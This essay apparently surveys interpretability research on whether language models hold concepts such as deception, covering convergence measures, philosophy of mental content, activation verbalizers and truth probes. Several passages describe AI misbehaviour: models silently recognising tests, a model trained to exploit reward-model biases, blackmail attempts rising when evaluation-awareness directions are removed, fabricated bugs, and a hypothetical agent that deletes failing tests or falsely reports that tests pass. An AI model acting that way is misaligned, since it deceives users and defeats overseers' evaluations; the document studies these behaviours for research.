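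Researchers often test for convergence between two models by comparing nearest neighbours. They give both models the same items, or give one model pictures and the other the matching captions, and find each item's k nearest neighbours in each model's activations. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment, compare the similarities between all pairs of items.

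Gröger and colleagues showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that both kinds of score can rise without any real convergence. The score two unrelated networks get by chance depends on their width. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. There are 144 possible pairs for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models, so larger models have more chances to match.

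To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that one model's activation for a dog might be paired with the other's for a bridge, and checked how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. After this correction, the trend for larger models to be more similar largely disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of activations, but it remained in measures that compare nearest neighbours. They called the weaker claim, that models converge on local neighbourhoods, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

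*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the models' representations became more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. But the correction may have removed too much, because Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score over many layers can itself make a trend in the whole arrangement disappear. They consider it an open question whether the whole arrangement converges.

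Agreement about neighbours leaves a lot of freedom in how a model groups things. Suppose two models place six items along a line:

| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 |
| Toy cat | 4 | 16 |
| Toy dog | 5 | 17 |
| Car | 20 | 20 |
| Lorry | 21 | 21 |

Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the models match perfectly when k is 1. But the best division into two clusters puts the toys with the animals in model A and with the vehicles in model B. In the same way, the same sentences could be nearest to a given lie in two models, while one model grouped lies with fiction and the other grouped them with threats.

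Model stitching is a more demanding test. Researchers connect the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a simple learned map, then check whether the combined network can do the task. If it can, the second network can use what the first one computes, which neighbour scores can't show. The map has to be simple because a flexible enough map could do much of the task itself.

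### Natural latents

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has tried to work out when different minds should arrive at the same category. A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly. Take two things that somebody can observe, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ. In Wentworth's theory, Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). To someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
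- **Redundancy:** P(Λ | X₁, X₂) = P(Λ | X₁) = P(Λ | X₂). Either observation alone gives as much information about Λ as both together.

Suppose a factory makes some coins that land heads 20 per cent of the time and others that land heads 80 per cent. Somebody tosses one coin 2,000 times. Let X₁ be the first thousand tosses, X₂ the second thousand and Λ the type of coin. Once we know the type, the first thousand tosses don't help us predict the second. We can also infer the type almost with certainty from either thousand, because there will be about 200 heads or about 800. The type of coin is therefore very nearly a natural latent. Davis's argument about blowholes and flippers relied on the first of these two properties, mediation.

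The two conditions give a reason to expect convergence. Suppose Λ can be computed exactly from either observation. Suppose also that a second model makes the same predictions using another variable, M, that meets only the mediation condition. Once M is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything computed from X₁ is independent of anything computed from X₂. But computing Λ from each always gives the same result, and the two results can be independent only if there is just one possible result. Knowing M is therefore enough to know Λ. If M is also a natural latent, the reverse holds too, and the two models have the same category under different names. Wentworth and David Lorell have proved approximate versions for cases where the conditions hold only roughly.

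Lying doesn't quite meet the conditions. Suppose a suspect says in an interview that he was in Leeds all evening, and later says that his train home from Leeds was late. Knowing that he is lying doesn't make these statements independent, because the first still helps us predict the second. To meet the mediation condition, a variable would also have to include the story he is telling. But if either half of the interview is enough to show that he is lying, the proof applies, and any variable that makes the two halves independent must include the information that he is lying.

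This result concerns only the information a model contains, so it is weaker than it sounds. The first half of the interview, word for word, also meets the mediation condition, since someone who already has it learns nothing more about the second half by rereading it. A network that simply stored the text would therefore satisfy the theorem without having any unit for lying.

### The same picture from different networks

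Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, give a reason to doubt that good performance leads to good internal organisation. They studied networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives the position of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every point. Plotting one neuron's activity across all the points also produces a picture.

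On the website Picbreeder, people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked and letting the networks that drew them mutate. One of the resulting networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull. The two networks' outputs matched, but their neurons looked radically different.

The researchers describe the trained network as fractured and entangled. In a fractured network, separate pieces do what one piece could have done. In an entangled one, things that should be independent affect each other, so changing the hair colour in a picture might also change the leaves in the background. The evolved networks were much closer to the ideal, in which each piece does one job and the network reuses it wherever that job comes up. When they varied individual weights, the evolved networks were far better at changing one aspect of the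 picture in a sensible way.

Symmetry is a simple example. If a neuron has the same value at equal distances to the left and right of the centre, a network can use it to make both halves of a face match. A fractured network might instead draw the two halves with unrelated components whose outputs happen to match. The face would look the same, but widening it would take two separate changes.

The results from one skull image don't directly support conclusions about language models. Training on a single fixed picture does little to make a network reuse anything, whereas a language model has to handle a very wide range of texts with the same weights. Picbreeder's networks also had a different history, because they drew other pictures before they reached the skull. Kumar and colleagues accept that gradient descent may not be to blame, and suspect that pursuing one fixed objective matters more.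 Their experiment still refutes the assumption that two networks with identical behaviour must work alike inside.

Much of the evidence for convergence is also compatible with fracture. Two language models could represent the same sentences as similar even if each used separate parts to process lies in emails and lies in negotiations. "Deception" would then be the analyst's name for several parts of the model, and steering one might not affect the others. Boxo and colleagues' many directions could be evidence of fracture, or they could all result from one process.

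### What agreement between models is evidence for

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how a regularity in the world can end up in a model. The world contains patterns, the training data inherit some of them, and a model generalises well only if it learns those patterns from the data. If separately trained models arrive at the same category, this is therefore some evidence that the category is natural. But models can agree for other reasons, and a researcher would need a different check for each:

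| Why two models might share a category | How to check |
|---|---|
| It reflects a regularity in the world | Compare models trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text |
| Their training texts follow the same conventions | Train a model on texts that don't |
| Their design produces it | Compare other designs and untrained networks |
| One model descends from the other or learned from its outputs | Look into how developers made them |
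| The researcher's method produces it | Use a method with different assumptions |

The table's second row matters a lot for deception. Nearly all language models are trained on overlapping collections of human writing, in which liars hesitate, over-explain and avoid people's eyes. Models that learned this stereotype would converge on the same category, but it might be a natural category only in fiction.

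Even when a category is natural, agreement between models is weak evidence about what any one model does with it. In Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, one value always matched the input but never affected the output. If twenty separately trained language models all represented some distinction this way, none of them would be using it, even though they agreed.

Agreement between models is indirect evidence that a model uses a category. A natural category usually helps with prediction, and training rewards prediction, so a model that has such a category probably uses it in some way. If interventions had shown that nineteen similar models used a category, we could reasonably expect a twentieth to use it too. But most of the evidence would come from those interventions, and the twentieth model would still be worth testing.

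A category that occurs in only one model may still be fully that model's own. For example, staff at a hospital might write "green folder" on the records of patients who are waiting for a second opinion. A model trained on those records might use the phrase to predict what happens next, and no other model would have the concept. Other models may lack it only because they were trained on different data. That explanation isn't available when a dictionary entry appears in one run of a sparse autoencoder but not in a second run on the same model, so the entry's disappearance casts doubt on the method.

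A search limited to features that many models share would miss concepts specific to one model, and some of these matter a great deal. For example, a model with a backdoor has to distinguish prompts that contain its trigger from prompts that don't. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, the category isn't natural in any sense and has no use in other models, but it determines when the backdoored model misbehaves.

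## What the cluster means, and whether the model can think with it

People who plant a backdoor in a model know exactly what the model has to recognise, because they choose the trigger. Researchers studying a "deception" cluster have to infer the category behind it from the inputs that activate the cluster and from its effects, and they can get it wrong even after interventions have shown that the network uses the cluster.

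Suppose a direction has a high reading on a fraudster's email, and steering against it makes the model more candid. These four texts would help a researcher to name it:

| Text | Someone tries to cause a false belief | Fiction | Something stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster's email | yes | no | yes |
| A villain's lie in a novel | yes | yes | yes |
| A solicitor's refusal to name a client | no | no | yes |
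| A fairy tale | no | yes | no |

If only the email gets a high reading, "deception" is a reasonable name. If the novel does too, the direction also responds to stories about deception. If the first three texts all do, "secrecy" fits better. A researcher who compared only fraudulent emails with honest ones couldn't tell these cases apart. The steering result doesn't help much, since a model that keeps fewer secrets will probably also seem more candid.

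Even all four readings don't settle what a direction means. A direction that responds to the first three texts could be a secrecy detector that works perfectly, or a deception detector that makes a mistake about solicitors. Choosing between these requires a theory of what makes a state mean one thing rather than another.

### The disjunction problem

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused the person's "cat" state, so on this theory the state represents cats or crumpled paper, and the person made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is an "or" statement.

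Another difficulty is that a state can become active without being caused by the thing it represents, even when no mistake is involved. For example, talk about somebody's childhood dog may remind a listener of a childhood cat. This happens in language models nearly all the time, because they mostly read about things rather than encounter them. A model's "deception" state might become active because someone in the text is lying, because the user has asked about a famous fraud, or because the system prompt forbids lying.

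The same problem affects the error rates of lie detectors. When a probe flags the solicitor's letter as deceptive, the researcher records a false positive. But this means only that the probe's reading disagrees with the researcher's label, and if the network's state means "secrecy", the network made no mistake.

The idea that a state represents whatever causes it under good conditions, such as a clear view of the cat, is difficult to apply to the "deception" state. It is hard to say which conditions are good for that state without first deciding what it is supposed to track.

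### What evolution selected the state for

In the 1980s the philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau proposed to solve this with biological functions. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound. Only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so pumping is the heart's function. A damaged heart that can't pump still has that function. Similarly, a state with the function of tracking cats still means "cat" when crumpled paper sets it off, so the theory allows for error.

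Philosophers who accept this much disagree about which part of the history counts. Their usual example is the frog, which snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Millikan looks at the systems that use the brain state behind the snap. The prey-catching system helped ancestral frogs only when they snapped at food, so the state means "frog food". Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the state. A frog's eye can't detect nutrients, so evolution can't have selected it for responding to them, and the state means "small, dark, moving thing". If a frog snaps at a dark pellet that someone flicks past it, it has made a mistake on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's. Nicholas Shea also appeals to useful effects, but adds that the state must carry information about what it represents. In the frog's pond the state carries information about both food and small dark things, so this requirement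 alone doesn't settle which of them it represents.

Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show how strange Millikan's answer can be. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a state that red things trigger and that they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb a hill to see something red, which keeps them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley. The mutation spread only because of this protection. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means something like "fewer snorf this way", even though a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would willingly approach a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence, whereas on Neander's theory the state just means "red".

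### Training as a kind of selection

Several of these philosophers accept that learning, as well as evolution, can give states their functions. Beckmann and Queloz endorse an argument by Mollo and Millière that training does this for language models. If training has given a state the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge, the model makes an error whenever the state is active for something else. This happened when the Anthropic researchers turned the bridge feature up to ten times its normal maximum, and Claude said its physical form was the bridge.

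Training isn't selection in the biologist's sense, but the philosopher Larry Wright's looser definition of function may be enough. He says a thing's function is to do X if it is there because it does X. A useful feature has a function in this sense, because training strengthened the weights behind it when they reduced the error. Side effects of training, like the accidental link between cats and the number 7 in the earlier toy model, don't.

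A "deception" state could easily be in the kimu's position. Suppose that early layers activate it when they detect stock phrases such as "to be perfectly honest", that later layers use it to make words such as "confessed" more likely, and that training kept this because it helped to predict text. On Neander's approach, the state means roughly "talks like a liar" (though Neander proposed the theory for perception, so applying it to a middle layer is a stretch). On Millikan's approach, it means something like "the text will go on to treat this speaker as a liar", because the later layers' use of the state reduced the error only when that was true. Neither meaning is deception, since neither covers a lie told in plain words that nobody in the text ever discovers.

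Functions can also change. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that evolution selected for flight, but flight is no longer their function. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection when deciding what a trait's function is. Fine-tuning may give the old state a new function if the model can earn reward by misleading a grader and the state helps it do so. Checkpoints saved during fine-tuning could help show when the function changed.

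Researchers can in principle examine a model's training data and objective, so they can know far more about its history than biologists know about that of ancestral frogs. But even a complete history would include both the liar's phrases and the exposure that followed, so the frog's problem remains. A researcher who says what a state "was trained to represent" should also say which part of the history determines that content.

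### Swampman

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the molecules there form an exact duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. This duplicate, called Swampman, walks and talks like Davidson. But it has no history of evolution or learning, so on selection-based theories its states have no functions and mean nothing. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports that in an informal survey of like-minded colleagues, this case was the most important reason for rejecting such theories. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* expresses the intuition against them by borrowing Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice* and asking whether Swampman doesn't laugh when tickled.

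The equivalent for networks is a model whose weights came from a random number generator and happen to match a trained model's exactly. A copy of a trained model isn't a Swampman, because its weights come from the original's training. The random model would give the same answers as the trained one, and every probe and swap would give the same results. But on a selection-based theory, its "deception" state would mean nothing.

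Defenders of these theories can accept this result. They usually see themselves as discovering what meaning is, much as chemists discovered what water is, and intuition was no guide to the composition of water. Still, a theory of meaning is in an awkward position if the meanings it assigns make no difference to anything the model does or will do.

On other accounts, only a state's present role matters. Those that Beckmann and Queloz describe, much like Harding's, require that the model uses the state and that this use explains its success. Swampman's states could meet both requirements.

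These accounts have more trouble explaining error. If a state's role includes everything it tends to do, then the state in the first example is never wrong, because responding to solicitors is part of its role. The role could be limited to what contributes to the model's success, which might exclude responding to solicitors, but success depends on the task, as it does in Harding's conditions, so something has to determine the task. If the analyst chooses it, the analyst has partly chosen the meaning. If training determines it, history matters after all. Beckmann and Queloz mention a third possibility, that correctness comes from people's assessments, which models receive both in training and in use.

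Predicting what a model will do next depends on the state's present role. The state's history helps when the present evidence fits several names for it, because the history may show which of those concepts the model had a chance to learn. For instance, if the training texts contained thousands of fictional liars and hardly any discreet solicitors, "secrecy" would be a less likely reading.

### Concepts that have no word

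All the candidate names so far have been English phrases. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that often no existing phrase will be right. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that correlated fairly well with whether a review was positive or negative and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

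Their best evidence comes from games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that surprised experts, and people still don't know what general idea lay behind it, if there was one. Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts that human players didn't have from the program AlphaZero, and taught them to four top grandmasters. So a machine can have a useful concept that people have no name for, and people can sometimes learn it.

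A new name for a cluster prevents people from assuming too much, but it doesn't explain anything. A researcher who renames a cluster "deception_M" still has to find out whether the cluster covers solicitors. The name also has to be useful, neither so narrow that it applies to only one activation nor so broad that it is as uninformative as "thing".

In their later experiment with invented words, Hewitt and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved the model from its usual answers towards the examples that defined the word. On average across seven traits, such as flattery and brevity, the invented words covered 92 per cent of that distance, the model's own descriptions 83 per cent, and its best one-word synonyms 39 per cent.

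The low score for synonyms isn't good evidence that English lacks the words, because the model's best synonym for the flattery word scored only 33 per cent, and English already has a word for flattery. The researchers also trained a word to make the model use "like" in almost every sentence. The word worked completely, but the model's description of it achieved only 32 per cent of the effect. A model can evidently respond to a word in a way that it can't fully describe.

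### Putting activations into words

Instead of proposing a name and testing it, a researcher can have a model describe an activation. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that resembles a sparse autoencoder with sentences in place of the dictionary. It uses two further models, both made from copies of the model under study:

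1. Record an activation from one of the model's middle or later layers, and scale it to length 1.
2. Insert it into the prompt of the first copy, the verbalizer, where the embedding of a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. Give only those paragraphs to the second copy, the reconstructor, which turns them back into a list of numbers.
4. Measure the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer write descriptions that lead to smaller distances.

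The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The untrained verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of texts written by another Claude model. This produced scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

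A high score doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. If the verbalizer wrote "honest" for every deceptive activation and "deceptive" for every honest one, and the reconstructor had learned the same swap, the reconstructions would be just as good. The initial training on summaries, and a penalty for drifting too far from it, keep the words close to their normal meanings.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying on quirks of wording. But these checks wouldn't detect a consistent swap of meanings, because replacing a misleading "honest" with "truthful" or "honnête" would mislead the reader in the same way. Such a drastic swap is unlikely after the initial training. It is easier to imagine a description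 using "deception" for something closer to "secrecy", particularly if the two produce similar activations, because the mistake would hardly change the loss.

The descriptions also contain false claims. In one about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that does not appear in the text. Claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to tell whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. A wrong detail can help the reconstructor if it suggests the right subject.

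Editing the descriptions gives better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house". In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to more odd numbers. This result is harder to explain as the model repeating a word from the edit, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. The researchers warn that the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle.

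### Auditing what a model leaves unsaid

Anthropic used the method before releasing Opus 4.6, partly to find out whether the model recognised tests without saying so. For each transcript, the researchers verbalized the activations at 50 random tokens and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that it recognised a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted it as aware in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. In ordinary coding sessions, they counted it as aware in 2 of 50 transcripts (4 per cent).

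The researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected, because they could not check directly what the model "believed". It rose when they steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. On eleven evaluations, rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise.

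These results show that the measure tracks something related to tests, but its name may be too specific. Both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the description "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as aware. A student can recognise an exam-style question in a magazine without thinking an exam is under way. The measure can also miss awareness. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the model said it was in a test more often than the measure detected awareness, probably because the 50 sampled tokens seldom included the relevant passage.

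In another case, a user asked for a sum and a rigged tool returned 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The description at that token referred to deception, which could suggest that the model had planned to deceive the user. But earlier descriptions contained no sign of such a plan, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering the mismatch. A separate method supported this conclusion, indicating that the model had computed 491 beforehand and relied on that result more than on the tool's.

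The researchers also tested the method on a model with a planted secret. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. AI agents using the verbalizer could discover the secret without seeing the training data. The verbalizer was itself made from this model, so its descriptions might have come from its own training rather than from the activations. But the descriptions from a verbalizer for a later layer, made from the same model, didn't mention reward models. This suggests that the descriptions depended at least partly on the activations.

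### From a meaningful state to a concept

Even a state with a clear meaning may not amount to a concept that the model has. Beckmann and Queloz set a fairly low standard, by which a model has a basic conceptual understanding of something when a single internal feature connects the thing's many different appearances. One feature for eyes responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face and to computer code that draws an eye. Another responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. They count knowing facts about a thing and grasping the principles behind those facts as further levels of understanding.

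This definition is useful because it describes what such features do and researchers can test for it. But it leaves out most of what people do with concepts. Someone who can think that Rover attacked Fluff can also think that Fluff attacked Rover, and can then wonder whether Fluff needs a vet. The bridge feature strongly affected Claude's conversation, but the researchers had turned it far above its normal strength.

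In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They took it from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a shopping plan, which a person can describe and revise, unlike the brain activity that controls breathing. The researchers looked for states that a language model can similarly report, control and reason with. They took no position on whether the model has experiences.

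They found these states with the J-lens, the method that Shone and Dunlap later used to read neurons. For each layer, it works out how a small change in an activation would affect the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. It then averages the effects over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in final activation / change in this layer's activation)

Multiplying J by the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context. Suppose moving along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 3, 1 and 2 in three texts, and moving along another changes it by 6, −3 and −3. The average effect is 2 for the first direction and 0 for the second, so only the first generally makes the model more likely to say "spider".

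At any token, only about 25 of these directions are clearly active in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that can be built from a few such directions the J-space. The J-space never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

### Report, control and reasoning

To test report, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens gave "Soccer". When they exchanged the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model said "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of many concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately. They did the same with questions that require an unstated step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has:

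| What they swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | Answer to a two-step question changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder contained about 93 per cent of the variation in the first test and at least 85 per cent in the second, so the J-space had far more influence than its small share would suggest.

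To test control, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" appeared in the J-lens readings but not in the output. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones. Telling it to ignore a subject produced weaker readings than telling it to concentrate on the subject, but stronger ones than not mentioning it. "Deliberate control" may overstate this, because mentioning a concept sometimes had almost as much effect as telling the model to focus on it.

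The reasoning tests are the most relevant to whether the model has a concept. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the question about legs changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers also applied the same swap to several questions. Replacing France with China changed the answers about the capital, language and continent to match. This worked in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

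A training experiment also supports the link between what a model could say and how it reasons. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to give an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one. They tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-space directions for words such as "honest" and "ethical" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model.

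### Words, concepts and what the model can't report

A model can be poised to say a word without having the concept. Each J-lens direction belongs to a token, so river banks and banks that lend money share one direction. The spider and France experiments partly answer this objection, because a tendency to say "ant" wouldn't by itself produce the number 6, but they do so only for the concepts and questions tested. One successful swap also isn't enough, since most of the 192 swaps at normal strength failed. Some may have failed because of the method, since the model's concept may not match any single token.

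What a direction means also remains uncertain even when the model can report the word. In the blackmail test, when Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "testing" from Sonnet 4.5, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. They describe what they removed as awareness of being evaluated, but it might have been a more general sense that the story was invented. "Fake" also appeared when Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results and when Opus 4.6 was about to fabricate a bug, so the same word accompanied both suspicion of someone else's deception and the model's own deception. In another transcript, "hiding" appeared as the model called a tool. Gurnee and colleagues traced the word to a system prompt that described tool calls as private, so the state seems to have tracked secrecy in that case.

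A model may also use a great deal of information that it can't report. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right width even though no number appeared in the J-lens. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked how long the line was, and changing those numbers changed the answer.

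If reporting is the test, the model has a concept of the line's width when someone asks about it, but not when it is breaking lines. That result seems acceptable if "having a concept" means being able to think with it. As a general requirement, though, reporting is too strict. AlphaZero has no vocabulary, yet grandmasters learned something from it that deserves to be called a concept. A better test is whether the model uses the same state for many purposes, including reporting.

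For a "deception" cluster, a researcher could copy the France experiment by replacing "lying" with "joking" and asking the model whether the listener has a false belief, whether the speaker owes an apology, and what will happen if the truth comes out. If all the answers changed accordingly, that would be good evidence that the model can think with the concept. It wouldn't show that the model uses it whenever it misleads someone. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised bad habit might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does.

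## Claims that a model represents deception

A detective can have an excellent concept of fraud without ever defrauding anyone, and so can a language model. When a "deception" cluster becomes active, it therefore matters what the model is doing at the time. A coding agent might be doing any of these:

| What the agent is doing | What the cluster may be responding to |
|---|---|
| Summarising a news story about a fraud | Text about deceit |
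| Writing a con man's lines for a user's play | A role the model is playing |
| Correcting a comment that says a function returns a list, when it returns a number | A statement the model has marked as false |
| Telling the user that the tests passed, after seeing them fail, so that the user will accept the work | The model's own attempt to mislead |

Only the false report about the tests supports the alarming claim that the model deceives people. In that report, the agent asserts something it believes is false in order to make the user believe it. If the agent hadn't registered the failed tests, its report would be a mistake. If it had registered them and said so, it wouldn't have misled anyone. If the user had asked for a sample dishonest report, the agent would have written something it took to be false without trying to make anyone believe it.

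A literally true statement can be deceptive. If an agent deletes the failing tests and then reports that every test passes, its report is true but implies that the code works. A detector that looked only for false statements would miss this.

### What would count as a belief

A language model trained to predict the next token might keep track of the truth because this helps it to predict text. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and one result was people who keep track of the truth, at least about some things. Some people object that a model can't believe anything because all it does is predict the next token. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this objection confuses what a system was trained to do with how it succeeds.

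Researchers can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may have no use for money. On the other hand, researchers can read and change every number inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, and that the model uses in working out what to write. They set four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

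- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: the marks fit together. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark its denial as false, and rewording the sentence shouldn't change the mark. The marks should also extend to combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- Uniformity: one way of reading the marks works for every subject, from the sizes of numbers to the merits of job applicants.
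- Use: the marks affect the output as beliefs would. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella, rather than a newspaper or an apple, for a walk in the rain. If a researcher pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it might recommend the newspaper instead.

Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If a researcher changes the model's representation of a noun from plural to singular, the verb it produces should change too. But a speaker can use the same true belief to lie or to tell the truth, so nobody can predict what a model will say from its beliefs alone.

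In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that an internal state counts as a belief only if it is supposed to be true. A false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef at a French restaurant. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to help it predict text. If a false but simple picture of the world does this best, nothing has gone wrong. On this argument, a base model may have no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Fine-tuning can change this, because people who rate the model's answers may reward truthful ones, and truth then becomes part of what the states are for.

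Herrmann and Levinstein's standards seem more useful for building a lie detector, because a state that tracks the truth and guides the output is worth reading whatever its purpose. But Hofweber and colleagues' argument implies that fine-tuning may give the model's states the purpose of matching the raters' opinions rather than the truth, since raters can reward only what they think is true.

### The search for a truth direction

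In 2022 and 2023 several groups tried to find a direction in activation space that separates true sentences from false ones. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and got high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from more than 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent (guessing would give 50), even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

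The probes had evidently detected something that accompanied truth in the original sentences, perhaps whether the words usually appear together. "Paris", "capital" and "France" usually do, but they also appear together in the false sentence "Paris is not the capital of France".

Burns and colleagues used no labels. They looked for a direction that gave coherent answers, so that if a sentence scored 0.9, its negation would score about 0.1. This is attractive because it works even for questions nobody can answer. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but we know it is either even or odd. But many properties other than truth are just as coherent. If most Westerners believe a sentence, they probably don't believe its negation, so "most Westerners believe this" also passes the test. In Herrmann and Levinstein's experiments, the method also failed when they rephrased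 sentences using negations.

Marks and Tegmark then looked for directions that worked across negations and combinations of sentences. They found that the best direction could differ even between closely related groups, such as positive and negative statements about cities. One of their explanations was that models represent the truth of various kinds of statement without having one feature for truth that covers them all. That would violate uniformity, at least for simple probes. But they also found that probes worked better at later layers for more complex sentences. A model may need to compute whether A and B are each true before it can compute whether "A and B" is true. If so, probing each kind of sentence at the right layer might still reveal a uniform representation.

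Researchers need sentences whose truth is settled to train and test a truth detector. Among those sentences, the true ones are also the ones that scientists accept and that are easy to check online, so the results can't show which of these properties the detector tracks. Goodman described the same problem with emeralds, where every observation that supports "all emeralds are green" equally supports "all emeralds are grue", meaning green if first observed before some future date and blue otherwise. Common misconceptions can separate truth from popular opinion, but only where researchers already know the answer, and people most want a truth detector for questions that researchers haven't settled.

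Since 2025 much of the work has moved from true and false sentences to honest and deceptive behaviour. The probes often do well on the kind of data they were made for, as those of Boxo and colleagues and *AgentDecept* did. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes similar detectors for cheating on a task's scoring. But the labels for behaviour are also doubtful, because researchers can't look up whether a model meant to deceive the way they can look up whether penguins fly.

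### Wrong answers under harm pressure

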